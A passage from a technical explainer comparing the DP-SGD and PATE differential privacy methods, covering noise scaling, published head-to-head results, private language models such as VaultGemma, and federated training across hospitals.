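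| Weights trained | 6,000 records | 60,000 records | 600,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,690 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 1 million | 26 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 86 million | 240 | 24 | 2.4 |

The average clipped gradient is never longer than $C$, so the noise is larger than the gradient wherever the table shows more than 1. Training can still work because the noise changes at each step and partly cancels out, while the gradient tends to point in a similar direction from step to step.

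The number of records DP-SGD requires therefore also grows as $1/\varepsilon$. In PATE this factor multiplies $N$, the number of records that ordinary training needs, whereas in DP-SGD it multiplies the number that would make the noise tolerable at $\varepsilon = 1$, which depends on the number of weights and steps. A hospital with more records than DP-SGD requires loses little accuracy to the noise. One with far fewer has to train a smaller network, or only some of the weights of a large one.

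Wenxuan Bao and Vincent Bindschaedler found a large effect of this kind in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. They used DP-SGD to adapt a pretrained image network to Caltech 256, a collection of photographs of objects. Accuracy was 30.6% when they trained all the weights and 80.7% when they trained only the last layer.

A larger network can't escape the problem by learning at a different speed. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, analysed a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs. They measured signal and noise by how far each can stretch a vector, and found that the ratio of noise to signal grows like

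$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\left(\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}} + \sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}\right).$$

Making every layer four times as wide doubles the ratio of noise to signal, and doubling the batch size at the same $\sigma$ halves it. The learning rate doesn't affect the ratio because it scales signal and noise equally.

Using the whole dataset at every step would take 1,000 passes over the data. Smaller batches need a smaller $\sigma$, so reducing the batch size at first saves computation without adding much noise to the average. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger batches bring diminishing returns beyond roughly $n\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$ records. In the example, that is about 1,900 records, or a thirtieth of the data.

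### What each method requires

| | DP-SGD | PATE |
|---|---|---|
| Records each model learns from | all $n$ | $n/k$ for each teacher |
| Private training runs | one, plus any for tuning | $k$ |
| Public inputs | optional, for pretraining | required, for the student |
| Training procedure | must give a separate gradient for each record | any |
| What the hospital can publish | the network | the noisy labels and the student |

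DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record, which some common network designs don't allow. Batch normalisation, for example, adjusts each record's values according to the other records in the batch, so developers have to replace it. PATE doesn't need its teachers' gradients, so the teachers can be random forests, or commercial language models whose gradients nobody outside the company can see.

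Tuning also affects privacy differently in the two methods. When a hospital tries several settings for DP-SGD on private data and keeps the best, the choice can reveal information, so it should count towards $\varepsilon$. Bao and Bindschaedler checked 11 papers on DP-SGD, and eight didn't account for this. In PATE, each teacher can try any number of settings on its own shard without increasing $\varepsilon$, because the patients in that shard still affect only one vote, but comparing results across shards does count towards $\varepsilon$.

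Both methods can protect all of a patient's records together. DP-SGD does so if the hospital draws batches of patients and clips each patient's combined gradient. A woman with 18 mammograms then has no more influence on a training step than a woman with one, whereas a PATE teacher can learn fully from all 18.

Training 250 teachers doesn't have to take more computation than training one network. If each teacher makes 100 passes over its 240 records, the total is 6 million gradient computations, the same as for one network making 100 passes over 60,000 records. DP-SGD is slower than ordinary training because it clips each record's gradient. Bao and Bindschaedler found that it took 8.5 times as long for a network trained from scratch and 1.5 times as long for a pretrained one.

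But the hospital has to store and query all 250 teachers. At four bytes per weight, a network with 10 million weights takes up 40 megabytes, so 250 take up 10 gigabytes. Labelling 1,000 X-rays takes 250,000 predictions. If a prediction takes a third as much computation as a gradient, that adds the equivalent of only 1.4 passes over the data. With a billion weights per teacher, storage rises to a terabyte, unless the teachers share a base model and differ in only a few weights, as in PMixED.

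### Head-to-head comparisons

A fair comparison would give both methods the same $\varepsilon$, the same public data and equally good networks. Published comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

In 2021, Uniyal and colleagues compared PATE with adding noise to gradients at the same $\varepsilon$, but apparently without giving both methods the same public data. PATE did better on a rare digit, and its results varied less over five runs. The comparison was about fairness to a rare class, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate overall.

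*DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* (2021) made a similar comparison for networks that generate images. Both methods treated rare and common digits unequally, but the effects were much smaller with PATE. Stronger privacy made the sizes of the generated classes more even with DP-SGD and less even with PATE.

*Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) compared versions of PATE and DP-SGD that let people choose their own $\varepsilon$, here 1, 2 or 3. It tried to equalise the public data available to the two methods by pretraining the DP-SGD network, without privacy, on PATE's public images. On MNIST, PATE reached about 97.2% accuracy and DP-SGD about 96.2%. On SVHN, PATE reached between 63% and 66%, depending on the version, and DP-SGD about 75%. The paper attributes the SVHN result to the difficulty of training good teachers on separate parts of the data.

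The comparison probably still favoured DP-SGD. Training a classifier ordinarily requires labels, so the DP-SGD network presumably started with correct labels for the public images, while PATE's student had only the teachers' noisy ones. The PATE student was also weak compared with the one that used *MixMatch*, which had reached 95.2% on SVHN at $\varepsilon = 0.97$, so a better way of learning from public images can matter more than the choice between PATE and DP-SGD.

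As on SVHN, DP-SGD was more accurate than PATE on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 results come from separate studies. Zhu and colleagues couldn't get PATE above 50% accuracy, even with $\varepsilon$ far above 10. Bao and Bindschaedler averaged 60.2% at $\varepsilon = 4$ over 500 networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Bao and Bindschaedler used a different network and probably more private images, so only part of the difference is due to the method.

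### How well reported gains hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler published their reproducibility study at a conference in 2024 and an extended version in August 2025. The study covers 11 techniques for improving DP-SGD on images, each of which its inventors presented as the best available. All 11 worked as reported in their original settings, but only seven kept their full advantage with other datasets or networks. Techniques that worked separately often didn't produce additive gains when combined.

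Strong privacy can also remove almost all of a technique's benefit. One of the most reliable techniques averages the gradients of several altered copies of each image before clipping. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at $\varepsilon = 8$, but only from 32.2% to 32.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It took 11 times as long as plain DP-SGD.

The random seed alone can change accuracy by several points. Over the 500 runs at $\varepsilon = 1$, which differed only in their seed, accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 45.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.6% to 97.3% on MNIST. PATE's one-point lead on MNIST in the 2023 comparison is therefore weak evidence, while DP-SGD's lead of about ten points on SVHN is too large to be luck. The seed study didn't test PATE, so it gives no reason to trust PATE's reported gains more than DP-SGD's.

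Pretraining raised accuracy much more than any of these techniques did. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.5% for a network trained from scratch and 97.8% for one pretrained on public images. The pretrained network reached 98.3% without privacy, so DP-SGD reduced its accuracy by half a point.

### Private language models

DP-SGD has also become practical for training language models from scratch, if the dataset is enormous. McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computation. They assumed that each person contributes one text of 512 tokens.

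The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, for example, it has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. More computation eventually stops helping, which happens at around $10^{20}$ operations and 114 million parameters with 100 million people's data and $\varepsilon = 1$. To train a billion-parameter model well, a developer might need data from a billion people, even at $\varepsilon = 10$.

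Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, at $\varepsilon = 2$. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the dataset. This is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 usually recommended for training without privacy.

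VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%, and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 6.0%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma was trained on the older Gemma 2's data. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training texts and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any of them, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some.

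VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, not one person. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data. By group privacy, the guarantee for seven copies of a sequence has an $\varepsilon$ of 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million.

Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics, then had it write articles on those topics. The real articles supported 37.7% of its claims when it was trained without privacy and 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the share was 31.6%, below the 32.9% it scored before training on the articles, so it had learned almost none of the new facts.

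A fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. Any private method should have difficulty with a fact that appears in only one record, and in PATE only one teacher would be trained on it. When the models hadn't learned a fact, they made something up instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often predicted text better than non-private ones while getting more facts wrong, so perplexity isn't a reliable way for a hospital to judge a model that writes discharge notes.

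Most hospitals would adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In their 2026 benchmark, Marek and colleagues compared four ways to do this with noisy gradients. The table gives the attacker's average AUC at $\varepsilon = 8$. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance.

| What training changes | Text unlike the pretraining data | Text like the pretraining data |
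|---|---|---|
| A learned prefix before the text | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The last layer | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Leakage varied widely at the same $\varepsilon$, and LoRA was one of the two safest methods for both kinds of text. A simpler attack found almost no leakage at $\varepsilon = 8$ on the unfamiliar text, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, so a hospital that tested its model only with that attack would be falsely reassured. None of the methods tested used voting teachers, so these results can't show whether PATE leaks less in practice.

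Recent work on PATE is much smaller in scale than VaultGemma. TabPATE and PATE-TabTransGAN, both from 2026, are research systems for tabular data.

### Hospitals that cannot pool their records

PATE seems well suited to medicine, where hospitals already hold separate parts of the data. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies, focusing on DP-SGD. They found that accuracy could hold up on well-structured imaging tasks, but strict privacy often reduced it severely, especially for complex or less common kinds of data. Most of the studies didn't compare the loss of accuracy across groups of patients.

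With federated learning, hospitals can use DP-SGD without sharing records. Each hospital computes gradients on its own patients and sends them to a server. Suppose 20 hospitals have 3,000 patients each. To train a million weights for 1,000 steps, each hospital sends a billion numbers. With PATE, each could train 44 teachers and send only its vote counts, which are 10,000 numbers for 1,000 X-rays and ten diagnoses. Because each hospital trains many teachers, PATE's guarantee covers individual patients, and PATE doesn't require hundreds of hospitals. But each teacher learns from only 68 patients, whereas the federated network learns from all 60,000.

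If the hospitals trust the server, it can add noise once to the total. Otherwise, each hospital can add the full amount of noise before sending anything, but this makes the noise in the total $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as large. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe secure multiparty computation, which lets hospitals compute a total without revealing their individual contributions. It could avoid the extra noise, but it requires more computation and communication.

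### When each method has the advantage

DP-SGD is the better choice when each shard has too little data for a model to learn the task, as the results on CIFAR-10 suggest. It is also the natural choice when the hospital can start from a good pretrained network and train only its last layer, because training so few weights adds little noise. Pretraining helps PATE too, but Zhu and colleagues found that it wasn't enough to make PATE work well on CIFAR-10. If the hospital has no public inputs and can't create realistic ones, it can't train a student with PATE.

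PATE has the advantage when the hospital can't compute gradients, for example because it uses a commercial model. PromptPATE worked in this setting with a single private example per teacher. PATE also does well when a small shard is enough to train a teacher and the student needs few labels. Its MNIST student reached 98.5% with 286 labels at a data-dependent $\varepsilon$ of 1.97, while Bao and Bindschaedler's DP-SGD networks averaged 98.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$. PATE had public images and a more favourable form of accounting, so the comparison shows only that splitting the data did little harm on an easy task. For rare diseases, Uniyal and colleagues' results favour PATE only with a moderate number of teachers.

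At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neither method works well unless the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. A model trained from scratch with DP-SGD reached only 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PATE's worst-case accounting requires 8,602 agreeing teachers for 1,000 labels.
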